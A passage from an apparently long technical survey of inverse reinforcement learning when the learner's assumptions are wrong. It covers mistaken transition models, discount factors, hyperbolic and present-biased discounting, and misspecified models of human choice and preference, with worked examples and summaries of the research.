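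The experiments used four gridworlds with γ = 0.99 and a fifth grid, with γ = 0.7, in which the reward depended on nearby coloured objects. Each environment had a noise level, the probability that a move landed the agent in a random cell. The expert's noise ranged from 0 to 0.2 and the learner's from 0 to 0.1. At the largest mismatch, the distance between the two transition models is nearly 0.4, and the theorem's bound at γ = 0.99 is about 20 times the largest possible loss.

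As the expert's environment became noisier than the learner's, the standard method did steadily worse, while the robust method stayed close to a planner that knew the true reward. With the learner's noise at 0.05, the robust method's performance stayed steady until the expert's noise reached 0.10 for α = 0.95, and 0.15 for α = 0.9. When the expert's environment was less noisy than the learner's, the standard method generally performed well and the robust one was sometimes slightly worse. This fits the small example, since an expert in a noisy environment visits many states by accident.

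The main comparison reports the robust method with whichever α performed best, which favours it. In practice, the paper recommends setting 1−α to about half the distance between the two environments, which requires at least a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics.

### Estimating the reward and the dynamics together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, try to get that estimate from the demonstrations themselves. Their problem has three unknowns: the expert's reward, the transition model she believes in and the true one. They choose all three to maximise

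Σ log π(a|s; reward, believed model) + Σ log P(s'|s,a; true model).

The choices determine the first sum and the outcomes determine the second. For the overconfident demonstrator, the outcomes show that the true success rate is 0.5, but her choices reveal only the product of her believed rate and the goal's value, which is 9. A believed rate of 0.9 with a goal worth 10 fits her choices perfectly, but so do 0.5 with 18 and 1 with 9, and more demonstrations will not distinguish between these combinations.

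In their experiments, Herman and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the expert knows the true dynamics. Her choices then provide evidence about the environment as well as her goals. An agent crossed a grid based on a satellite image, where moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in forest. The reward had two components, the brightness of the image and a bonus for reaching the goal. An expert who avoids the forest provides little data about moves there, but her detours suggest that it is hard to cross.

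The joint method recovered the transition model and the expert's policy more accurately than two methods that first estimated the dynamics from outcomes alone, especially when demonstrations were scarce. It also predicted the expert's behaviour better when the researchers transferred the learned reward and transition model to a second satellite image.

This gain depends on the expert being right. From the overconfident demonstrator's behaviour, the method would infer a success rate of 0.5 and a goal worth 18, with no sign of a problem. If an expert wrongly believed that the forest was impassable, she would never enter it and so never find out she was wrong. The method could then treat her belief as a fact about the forest, or infer that she dislikes dark terrain.

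*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same ambiguity in larger problems. Fitting only the expert's choices raises the reward of those actions and makes the believed dynamics more favourable to them. The paper notes that, without further constraints, high reward looks the same as falsely optimistic dynamics. Adding the obvious constraint, that people's beliefs are close to the truth, would favour the wrong answer of 18 for the overconfident demonstrator.

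### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

If the reward is known, as it was for the tennis players, we can infer people's beliefs from their choices. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) therefore first observe a person on tasks whose rewards they know and infer her internal dynamics, meaning what she thinks her actions do. They then use those dynamics to infer her reward on new tasks.

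The learner can infer what success rate the overconfident demonstrator believes in if it knows that the goal is worth 10 and the safe action 6. She takes the risky action 95% of the time, which means that she values it at 9 and so believes in a success rate of 0.9. When an unknown goal replaces the first one, she takes the risky action 77% of the time, which means that she values it at 7.2. Using the believed rate of 0.9, the learner correctly infers that the new goal is worth 8. If it assumed that she knew the true rate of 0.5, it would infer 14.4.

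In larger problems, Reddy and colleagues search for the internal dynamics under which a soft-optimal person would most likely have made the observed choices. One training task is often not enough, because a belief that every action leads straight to the target can explain almost any choices. They therefore use several tasks with different rewards and the same internal dynamics. They can also assume that the person's only mistake about the dynamics is to confuse the effect of one available action with that of another.

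They tested reward inference on a 7-by-7 grid with a simulated user whose controls were scrambled, so that pressing left might move it down. The user acted sensibly given its own beliefs about the controls. Standard IRL, which assumed that the user knew the real controls, failed to learn useful rewards, but it learned accurate rewards when it used the inferred internal dynamics instead. A variant of the method of Herman and colleagues, which estimated the reward and the internal dynamics together, did better than chance but much worse than inferring the dynamics first and then the reward. Because the user's choices were nearly optimal only under the dynamics it imagined, using the learned reward to plan in the real environment already requires the reward to transfer to different dynamics.

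The study with people tested whether the inferred beliefs could help twelve participants play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The algorithm inferred that they acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant then used these beliefs to work out where each player was trying to go, and chose the action that would take the lander there under the game's actual dynamics.

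With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

This is weaker evidence about beliefs than it may seem. Someone who knows the true speed but reacts slowly could play much the same way, and the paper acknowledges that people may plan with a simplified model even when they know the real one. The assistant also cut the lander's average speed by 30%, which could have made the game easier whatever the players believed, and the study had no condition that only slowed the lander. It also did not test whether the method recovers a person's reward.

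The method also requires tasks with known rewards and a model of the real dynamics, and the person's beliefs must stay fixed while the learner observes her. In the continuous tasks, the internal dynamics had at most seven parameters. Reddy and colleagues say that the algorithm could in principle work with unknown rewards, but that in practice this usually makes the person's actual beliefs too hard to find.

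### Other evidence about what people believe

Later methods also need some information beyond the choices themselves. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns from data how behaviour relates to reward, without specifying in advance what mistakes people make. In principle that covers false beliefs, as long as the people in the training data make the same kinds of mistake as the people whose rewards are inferred later.

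*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) cites a 2021 economics result that recovers both people's preferences and their false beliefs about transitions. The result requires sufficient variation in people's choices and exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that certain variables do not affect certain parts of the model. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* describes 2021 work by An, Hu and Xiao, who also infer beliefs without assuming that those beliefs are correct. For problems with no fixed end, they must assume that people predict at least one part of the environment correctly.

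Another approach is to track what a person has had the chance to see. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) does this for someone in a household, where objects may move while she is out of the room. The system's estimate matched her beliefs substantially better than the true state of the house did. The system estimated her beliefs about where things are, not about what actions do, and the experiment assumed that she noticed everything in view.

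*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers people who give feedback on an AI system's behaviour instead of demonstrating a task, and who may see only part of what the system did. It models the probability a person assigns to each sequence of events that could have produced what she saw, so that the learner can treat her rating as a judgement of what she thinks happened.

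Inferring beliefs and rewards together remains difficult. *MA-UITD* (2026), which infers the rewards of several interacting agents, first estimates the agents' predictive beliefs from their behaviour and then infers rewards given those beliefs. It leaves joint inference to future work.

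## Wrong discount rates and planning horizons

A discount factor multiplies the value of a delayed outcome, just as a probability multiplies the value of an uncertain one. A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor therefore makes a similar mistake to one that assumes the wrong probability of success, but its error compounds with every step of delay.

### An outcome that arrives late

A demonstrator chooses among three outcomes, A, B and C, which are worth 1, 3 and 2 to her. A and C arrive at once, and B arrives one step later. Her discount factor is 0.5, so B is worth only 1.5 to her when she chooses. If she is soft-optimal at temperature 1, she picks C 51% of the time and B 31% of the time.

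The learner is given the values of A and C and how long B takes, but it assumes a discount factor of 0.9. From her choices, it correctly infers that B is worth 1.5 at the moment of choice. It then divides by 0.9 instead of 0.5, getting a value of 1.67 for B on arrival.

This does no harm in the source environment. A planner that also uses 0.9 values the delayed B at 0.9 × 1.67 = 1.5, so it ranks C first, B second and A last, as the demonstrator does. But suppose B arrives immediately in the target environment. Discounting no longer affects the choice, and B is the best option. The planner values B at only 1.67, so it takes C and gets 1 less reward than B would give.

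If the learner's estimate of B's worth were fixed at 3, it would instead infer a penalty of 1.2 for choosing B. It would then value an immediate B at 1.8 and also pick C.

The error would not show up in a target environment that kept B's delay. If C started to fail half the time, for example, it would be worth 1 on average, and the planner would correctly switch to B. An engineer who ran only this test would see the reward transfer to new dynamics and might wrongly conclude that the reward was safe to reuse.

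For an outcome that arrives after a delay of d steps, the rule is:

inferred value = true value × (demonstrator's discount factor / assumed discount factor)^d.

A learner that overestimates someone's patience undervalues whatever she had to wait for, and one that underestimates it overvalues those outcomes. Small errors in the discount factor matter when delays are long. If the true factor is 0.95 and the learner assumes 0.99, it infers 13% of the true value for an outcome 50 steps away. If the true factor is 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.95, it infers nearly eight times the true value.

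### Inference and planning can use different discount factors

Reward transfer involves the demonstrator's discount factor γ, the factor γ̂ that the learner assumes when it infers the reward, and the factor γ' that the planner uses in the target environment. Hao and colleagues allow γ' to differ from γ but assume that γ is known.

A difference between γ and γ' need not be a mistake. If the demonstrator's impatience is a preference the planner should respect, γ' should be 0.5. If it is a weakness she would like help with, or if the planner works for someone more patient, 0.9 may be right. The delayed B is then worth 2.7, more than C.

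The table shows how the planner values B, and what it chooses, for each combination.

| γ̂, for inference | γ', for planning | Inferred value of B | B one step late | B immediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 (C) | 3 (B) |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 (B) | 3 (B) |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.67 | 1.5 (C) | 1.67 (C) |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.83 (C) | 1.67 (C) |

When the learner uses the demonstrator's true discount factor for inference, the planner makes the right choice for whatever level of patience it is given. When the learner uses 0.9 for both inference and planning, the planner copies the demonstrator's impatient choice of C while B is late. That is right if the planner should share her impatience, but it loses 0.7 if the planner should be patient. Correcting the factor to 0.5 only for planning makes B look worse than A, so the planner would take A and lose 0.5 if C were unavailable.

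The general formula for the error after transfer gives the same picture. If the transition model is correct and does not change, the error that remains after removing potential shaping in the target is

(γ' − γ̂)PV̂ − (γ' − γ)PV.

If the planner has the same discount factor as the demonstrator, the second term disappears and the distortion equals the first term. If the planner uses the discount factor that the learner assumed, the first term disappears. The planner's valuations then match the demonstrator's, and the second term measures how far they are from those of someone with discount factor γ'.

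If the learner has the right discount factor but the planner uses a different one, the error is (γ' − γ)P(V̂ − V), which comes from ambiguity about the reward. This problem doesn't arise in the table because the learner is told that choosing B gives no reward until B arrives. Without that information, it might infer a reward of 1 for choosing B and another 1 on arrival, which has the same value at a factor of 0.5, since 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. A planner with a factor of 0.9 would value this version of B at 1.9 instead of 2.7, and would wrongly pick C.

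### Shortening the horizon on purpose

The discount factor determines how far ahead a planner looks. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its value, and at 0.9 it counts for almost nothing. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) argue that a learner with few demonstrations should assume a lower discount factor than the true one.

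Their explanation is overfitting. A planner that looks further ahead can produce more distinct policies, so a learner with little data has more ways to fit the demonstrations and still be wrong elsewhere. Their count of policies effectively assumes that the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed. If rewards can vary freely, a planner with any discount factor can produce any policy, so the argument needs some limit on the rewards.

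With R as the largest possible reward, their main theorem says that the loss is at most

2R/(1−γ̂)² × √(log(|S||Π|/2p) / 2N) + R(γ−γ̂) / ((1−γ)(1−γ̂)).

Here N is the number of observed state-action pairs, |S| the number of states, |Π| the number of policies that planning with γ̂ can produce, and p the probability that the bound fails. Raising γ̂ towards the true γ increases the first term, which reflects limited data, and reduces the second, which reflects short-sighted planning, so an intermediate γ̂ may be best.

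The bound is too loose to show that this happens in practice. When γ is 0.99 and γ̂ is 0.9, the second term alone is 90R, while no policy can lose more than 100R. The proof also shows only that some reward consistent with the data is close to the true one, but an algorithm may choose a different reward.

The experiments provide better evidence. Xu and colleagues tested four types of task, with ten random environments for each and a true discount factor of 0.99. Two types were grids of 100 and 225 cells with a few rewarding goals, and in the other two the reward depended on nearby objects. For each environment and amount of data, they tried 20 discount factors below 0.99. They inferred a reward with each factor from 80% of the demonstrations and kept the factor whose reward best predicted the remaining 20%. They then counted the states in which the resulting policy chose a different action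 from the expert.

The best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four types of task and for every amount of data, with both IRL algorithms tested. When data was scarce, errors usually fell as the assumed factor rose, then increased sharply beyond an intermediate value. Factors chosen using held-out data did almost as well as those chosen with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

But Xu and colleagues scored every policy in the expert's environment and planned with the same shortened horizon they had used for inference. Errors in the reward and the discount factor can cancel in that setting but may not after transfer. Suppose a goal worth 10 is 20 steps away and the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.99, so the goal is worth 8.2 to her at the start. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 has to infer that the goal is worth 67 to explain why she heads for it. The table shows what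 happens if the distance changes and the planner keeps using 0.9.

| Distance to the goal | True value at the start | Value to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 9.5 | 39.7 |
| 20 steps (source) | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 40 steps | 6.7 | 1.0 |

The planner would turn down an immediate reward of 20 to reach the goal by a shortcut, but would give up the goal for an immediate reward of 2 if it had to take a detour.

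One of the paper's findings also suggests that the benefit may not transfer. With plentiful data, one of the two algorithms matched the expert well even at very low discount factors. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm matching the expert's actions step by step, which requires little reasoning about the future. A reward inferred this way is close to a copied policy, and learned rewards are supposed to transfer better than copied policies. Validating on held-out demonstrations does not help, because they come from the same environment and a wrong discount factor can predict them just as well.

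A shortened horizon is therefore reasonable for imitating someone where she was observed, or where delays are similar. When delays change, it is reasonable only if the reduction in overfitting outweighs the distortion, which Xu and colleagues did not test.

### What reveals a person's discount factor

Economists usually fix the discount factor in advance, but estimates differ substantially between populations and kinds of decision. Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study how to infer the factor from choices instead, using anything that changes a person's future but not what she gets now.

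One example is a study of prescription drug insurance in the United States. Patients paid 25% of their drug costs while their total for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A patient who ignores the future cuts back only when the price rises, while one who looks ahead cuts back earlier if she expects to reach the $2,510 threshold before the end of the year. The comparison works if a prescription is worth as much to a patient just below the threshold as far from it.

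Several discount factors can fit such evidence, although many empirical papers treat it as enough to determine just one. Suppose an economist watches someone choose B when it is one step away, and again when it is two steps away. The economist knows that B is worth 3 on arrival, but not how much effort it takes to choose it. The effort is the same both times, so it cancels in the comparison, leaving only the value lost by waiting one more step, 3γ − 3γ².

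If that loss in value is 0.27, the discount factor could be 0.9 or 0.1, because a patient person barely minds waiting another step and a very impatient one already cared little about B. A third observation, with B moved from two steps away to three, would distinguish them because the move reduces B's value by 0.24 for the patient person and 0.03 for the impatient one.

Abbring and Daljord construct a similar case with three states and two options, in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same choices. They show that one restriction of this kind generally leaves only a finite number of possible discount factors below any cutoff less than 1. Only one discount factor is possible in some problems, such as deciding when to stop an activity or replace a machine, where stopping or replacing ends the effects of earlier choices.

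Demonstrations from several people can also help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that a learner can recover a reward up to a constant from demonstrations of it under two different discount factors, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a condition for doing this when both experts act in the same environment. Both results assume that the learner knows the two discount factors.

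*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried every pair of discount factors between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, in a toy environment with two experts. For each pair, there was a reward that reproduced both experts' policies exactly. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks, with an error above 0.5 on the paper's measure. In the paper's main tests, however, only the true discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so observing several experts can sometimes rule out the wrong discount factors.

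### People who abandon their plans

So far we have assumed that the demonstrator discounts exponentially, with the same factor for every step of delay. In studies of people and other animals, hyperbolic discounting fits the data better. It gives a reward after a delay of t steps the weight 1/(1+kt), where k measures impatience. The first few steps of delay reduce this weight by the largest proportion, and each later step reduces it by a smaller one.

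Hyperbolic discounting can make people change their minds as time passes. With k = 1 and delays measured in days, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her now. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 she will take the $100. Exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out such reversals.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership that costs 1. Exercising at the next step takes effort valued at −16 and brings a benefit of 30 one step later. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person prefers it to going home. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she prefers to go home.

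Her behaviour depends on how she deals with this conflict. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person expects to exercise, joins, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she would not exercise, so she never joins.

A learner that assumes exponential discounting will misread two of the three. Suppose that it knows all the rewards and sees the sophisticated person go home. It concludes that her discount factor is below 0.59, the point at which the plan stops being worthwhile. Now let the target environment offer a membership that commits her to exercising. She values it at 1 and would join, but a planner with the inferred discount factor refuses. (She would regret joining one step later, so whether refusing is a mistake depends on which of her preferences should count.)

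No exponential discount factor explains the naive person's behaviour, because paying for a membership and then going home is worse than just going home. A learner that does not know the rewards could infer that she enjoys buying memberships. A planner maximising that inferred reward would buy one even from a gym she could never visit.

### Inferring preferences from inconsistent choices

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a learner that allows for people who discount hyperbolically, whether naively or with sophistication, and for people who do not discount. The learner starts with a range of possible preferences, beliefs, and levels of impatience and randomness, then uses Bayes' rule to work out which combinations best explain a person's choices.

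In their main example, a person walks through a small town to find somewhere to eat. A vegetarian café offers more in total, but a doughnut shop is more tempting close up. A naive person sets out for the café along the shortest route, passes the doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated person takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

Evans and colleagues then showed the learner three trips by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The learner gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. If someone used the inferred preferences to order her lunch a day ahead, when temptation is weaker, the two models would lead to different meals.

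A probability of 0.59 only weakly supports the café, and it rises if the learner initially considers random behaviour less likely. False beliefs also complicate the inference. If a nearby noodle shop is closed, she might have taken the long route to avoid doughnuts, or because she wanted noodles and did not know the shop was closed.

The researchers also asked 120 people to explain the naive and sophisticated routes. Participants rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. They had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café, so this explanation was partly built into the task. The result shows that people find this kind of inference natural, but not whether the inferred preferences are correct.

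It would also be risky to assume that everyone is naive or that everyone is sophisticated. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) points to extensive evidence that people reason in both ways, depending on the context.

### Knowing how someone discounts may not be enough

Even if the learner knows exactly how a person discounts, and whether she is naive or sophisticated, her choices can still leave the reward too ambiguous for planning with a different discount function. Skalse and Abate show this for noisy versions of three types of agent, including naive and sophisticated ones, in environments that always end within a fixed number of steps.

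For the naive and sophisticated types, they prove that behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. Two rewards fit the behaviour equally well if, within each state, switching from one to the other changes the value of every action by the same amount. These changes have no simple formula, but one can construct them by working backwards from the end of the problem.

Such changes cancel out under the person's own discounting but generally not under another kind. This happened with the delayed B, when the learner moved part of B's value from arrival to the moment of choice. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem arises in almost every environment of this type. It occurs whenever the person's actions affect the chance of reaching some state and the two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away. For any true reward, there is then another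 reward that produces the same observed behaviour but a different policy under the new discounting.

With k = 1, a hyperbolic discounter gives a reward one step away a weight of 0.5. The theorem therefore applies if the planner discounts exponentially with any factor other than 0.5. At 0.5, the two give the same weight to rewards one step away but different weights to later ones, and a second theorem shows that the problem still arises in some environments.

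This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to help people plan more consistently than they do on their own. But the theorems show only that a misleading reward exists, not that a learner is likely to choose it or that the loss would be large. They also cover only the ambiguity that remains when the learner's model is correct. Skalse and Abate leave to future work the case where the learner assumes the wrong discount function.

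Economists face a similar difficulty with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a simpler model of inconsistent choice. In this model, a reward t steps away has the weight b × δ^t, where the factor b further reduces the weight of any reward that is not immediate. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) studies sophisticated people who discount in this way. Without restrictions on the rewards, every combination of b and δ fits their choices perfectly. Two restrictions of the kind used for the insurance patients usually narrow these combinations to a finite number if the data covers at least three periods.

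The simulations show that the data determines the product b × δ much more precisely than b or δ alone. This matters if delays change, because different values of b and δ can have the same product but give different weights to later rewards. Someone with b = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 gives a reward one step away a weight of 0.45, and so does someone with b = 0.9 and δ = 0.5. If the reward moves to two steps away, the weights are 0.41 and 0.23.

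Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for behaviour that shows present bias more directly, such as preference reversals or a willingness to restrict one's own future choices, as some people do when they lock up their savings so that they cannot spend them later. The gym membership that commits its holder to exercising would provide similar evidence, because the sophisticated person would sign up for it and an exponential discounter with a factor below 0.59 would not.

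## Wrong models of how people choose

A learner that knows a person's environment and discount factor can still infer the wrong reward if it is wrong about how she chooses. She might make random mistakes, plan only a few steps ahead, or overestimate her chances when the prize is large. The same reward would lead to different behaviour in each case.

### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors each of the three standard behavioural models tolerates in the source environment (Theorems 56 to 59). They assume unlimited data and a correct transition model and discount factor. The table shows the conditions the demonstrator must meet for the inferred reward to have the right optimal policies, or to rank all policies correctly.

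| Learner assumes she is | Right optimal policies if she | Right ranking of all policies if she |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | is Boltzmann-rational at any temperature |
| Soft-optimal | meets a condition with no simple description | is soft-optimal at any temperature |
| Optimal | fits the model exactly | has one state and two actions to choose from, and fits the model exactly |

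The Boltzmann model is the most robust to wrong assumptions about how people choose. A Boltzmann learner gives higher Q-values to actions that the demonstrator takes more often. If she takes the best actions most often, they get the highest Q-values, regardless of how her mistakes are distributed among the other actions. But if she takes an inferior action most often, that action gets the highest Q-value. The requirement that she takes every action is less restrictive than it looks, because most learners would treat an action she never takes as one she takes very rarely.

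A soft-optimal demonstrator can violate the condition. Suppose the commuter has two equally good buses at the stop. Walking is worth 7.5 and going to the stop is worth 7.2, so she should walk. But if she is soft-optimal at temperature 1, having two buses raises the stop's value to 7.8, and she goes there on 58% of mornings. A Boltzmann learner infers that the stop is better, and a planner using the learned reward loses 0.3 even though the environment hasn't changed.

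The opposite mistake also causes losses. Suppose walking is worth 7 and the commuter is Boltzmann-rational, so she slightly prefers the stop. A soft-optimal learner attributes part of the stop's appeal to having several buses to choose from, and infers that a ride is worth 7.3 instead of 8. A planner that only maximises reward then values the stop at 6.6 and walks, losing 0.2.

Under the optimality model, the learner can identify the optimal policies only if it assumes that the demonstrator takes all of the best actions and no others. If she departs from this behaviour at all, the learner infers the wrong set of best actions. For example, if a driver usually takes the right exit but once takes the wrong one, the learner concludes that she likes both exits equally.

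### Why the right optimal policy is not enough after transfer

The Boltzmann model's tolerance covers only the best actions in the source environment. Suppose a demonstrator chooses among outcomes worth 10, 9 and 0, and picks the best with probability 0.9 and each of the others with 0.05, perhaps because she sometimes presses the wrong button.

A Boltzmann learner at temperature 1 infers that the best outcome is worth log(0.9/0.05), or 2.89, more than either of the others, and that those two are worth the same. A planner with this reward picks the best outcome in the source environment. If that outcome is unavailable in the target environment, the planner gives the other two the same value, although their true rewards are 9 and 0. Breaking the tie at random loses 4.5 on average.

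The loss can be larger. If she mistakenly chooses the worthless outcome 6% of the time and the outcome worth 9 only 4% of the time, the learner ranks the worthless outcome higher. The planner then picks the worthless outcome whenever the best one is unavailable, and loses 9. This demonstrator still takes every action sometimes and the best one most often, so the guarantee for the source environment holds.

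This can matter even when the best outcome is still available. Suppose that outcome now fails one time in five and brings nothing when it does. It is then worth 8 on average, so the outcome worth 9 is the better choice. In the original version with equal slips, the planner values the unreliable outcome at 2.3 and the other at 0, so it stays with the unreliable one and gets 1 less on average than it could have.

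A true Boltzmann demonstrator would have picked the outcome worth 9 about 27% of the time and the one worth 0 about three times in 100,000. The learner relies on mistakes that lose more reward being rarer than those that lose less, by exactly the assumed amount. When people make mistakes for reasons unrelated to the reward lost, the frequency of each mistake does not indicate the value of the option chosen.

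### A wrong temperature

The only error that leaves the full ranking of policies intact is a wrong temperature. A Boltzmann-rational person's choices depend on β times the differences in Q\*. If the learner assumes β̂ instead, the true reward multiplied by β/β̂ predicts the same behaviour, because multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies Q\* by the same number:

β̂ × (β/β̂) Q\* = β Q\*.

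A soft-optimal person who maximises R + αH also maximises (α̂/α)R + α̂H, so a learner that assumes the weight α̂ can again explain her behaviour with a rescaled reward.

A wrong temperature only multiplies the learned reward by a positive constant. This leaves the best policy unchanged under every transition model and discount factor, so the wrong temperature does no harm of its own after transfer.

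Skalse and Abate give a reason to expect something similar from other behavioural models. If behaviour varied continuously with the reward but did not depend on its scale, shrinking any reward towards zero would leave the behaviour unchanged, so it would have to match the behaviour for a reward of zero. All rewards would then produce the same behaviour. A continuous model that predicts different behaviour for different rewards must therefore depend on scale, and a learner can often get that dependence wrong without changing how policies rank.

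Scale matters if the planner stays noisy. If one outcome is worth 2 more than another, a Boltzmann planner with β = 1 picks the better one 88% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 2 for a demonstrator whose true β is 1 infers a gap of only 1. With that inferred reward, the same planner picks the better outcome 73% of the time, and its average loss rises from 0.24 to 0.54. A planner that also used β = 2 would pick the better outcome 88% of the time again, because the two errors would cancel.

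Scale also matters when the learner already knows some rewards, since it cannot rescale those. For the commuter with one bus, walking is worth 6 and lateness 0. If the learner knows both values but assumes β = 2 when her true β is 1, it infers that going to the stop is worth only 0.6 more than walking, instead of 1.2, and that a punctual arrival is worth 9.17 instead of 10. If the buses in the target environment always run on time and a taxi worth 8.5 is available, going to the stop is worth 9, but the planner values it at 8.25 and takes the taxi.

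A similar problem arises when a learner pools choices from people who are not equally careful. Suppose two people share a reward function. The first has β = 1 and chooses between two routes, one of which is worth 2 more. The second has β = 0.5 and chooses between two hotels, one of which is worth 3 more. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both infers a gap of 2 between the routes and 1.5 between the hotels. If a planner using these estimates can make only one of the two upgrades, it picks the better route and gets 1 less reward than if it had picked the better hotel.

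A single person whose attention varies would mislead the learner in the same way. Theorem 57 allows the true temperature to depend on the reward function as a whole, so people may be more careful when the overall stakes are higher, but the temperature must be the same in every state.

### Systematic biases

Many human errors are systematic. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of imperfect demonstrator, each by changing one part of the equation that defines Q\*. One kind was Boltzmann-rational. Others overestimated or underestimated their control over random events, were too optimistic or pessimistic, weighed losses differently from gains, or cared about the peak reward instead of the total. The remaining three were short-sighted because they had a low discount factor, planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, or discounted hyperbolically.

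The main test used 20 random environments with 10 states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 possible reward functions. The learner watched between 3 and 30 actions and used Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each reward function. Its score was the log loss, which is minus the log of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. A learner that considered all 64 equally likely would score 4.16.

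The learner scored far worse when it assumed that a biased demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, with β = 10, than when it used the correct model. This gap was much larger than the differences in score between biases when the learner modelled each one correctly. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations. This can happen because a wrong model can make the learner confident in the wrong reward. If it gives the true reward a probability of 0.1%, its log loss is 6.9.

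In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that mistook a low discount factor for a fixed planning horizon, or the reverse. These results are for particular simulated biases, though, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* shows that small errors in a behavioural model can, in the worst case, cause large errors in the inferred reward.

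In one gridworld example, a learner misreads a person who plans at most four steps ahead. The grid has holes to avoid and two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4. The person heads for the nearer reward because the other is beyond her horizon, but the learner assumes she is Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational person would do this only if the nearer reward were not much smaller than the farther one, so that is what the learner infers. If a new layout put both rewards within easy reach, the right choice would depend on the comparison the learner got wrong.

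None of these experiments changed the dynamics. Most measured how well the learner identified the reward, and the rest scored its policy in the environment where it had learned. A policy can score well there even when the inferred reward is far from the true one. In one driving test, a simulated driver planned seven steps ahead as it merged between two other cars, and the learner knew this horizon. The reward weights the learner inferred had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 to the true ones, where 1 would mean that they were proportional. Optimising the inferred weights in the same traffic still earned 86% of the best return, on a scale where driving straight on at constant speed earned 0.

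The driver's good planning was part of the problem. In a related test with four possible preferences about speed, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever preference it had, so the learner found out almost nothing about that preference. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when it cared enough about speed. A learner that knew this driver planned three steps ahead got about half the information it needed. In the random environments, every bias except the unequal weighing of gains and losses made the demonstrator, at some strength of the bias, more informative than a perfectly rational one, provided that the learner modelled the bias correctly.

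Chan and colleagues consider new dynamics in a proof. Suppose a person can go to a place with reward θ, a positive whole number, or to one with reward −1. A perfectly rational person always goes to the first, so her choices don't show how large θ is. A Boltzmann-rational person goes to the second less often when θ is larger, so θ can be inferred from how often she does. In the target environment, one action always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives θ with probability 2/5 and −1 otherwise. A planner should take the second action only if θ is at least 2, which it can learn only from the Boltzmann-rational person's choices.

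This benefit depends on the learner assuming the right temperature, because the cost of 1 fixes the scale. If θ is 3 and her β is 1, a learner that assumes β = 2 infers that θ is 1. The planner then refuses a gamble that is worth 0.6 on average.

### When people compare clips of behaviour

Instead of watching demonstrations, a learner can show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer. It then needs a model of how a reward produces a preference. The usual one assumes that people add up the reward within each clip:

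P(prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward in A − reward in B))).

This form, in which the odds depend on a difference between two scores, is called the Bradley–Terry model.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge clips of behaviour by regret rather than by total reward. Regret here is how far each decision fell short of the best one available, V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a), added up over the clip. In a maze where every step has a reward of −1, a clip of someone taking two steps towards the exit has the same total reward, −2, as a clip of her taking two steps away from it. Most people would still prefer the first clip, which has less regret.

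They tested this with 50 people and 1,812 comparisons. Participants first learned to direct a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50 and most moves cost $1. They then compared pairs of three-move clips. The regret model predicted their choices with a log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing.

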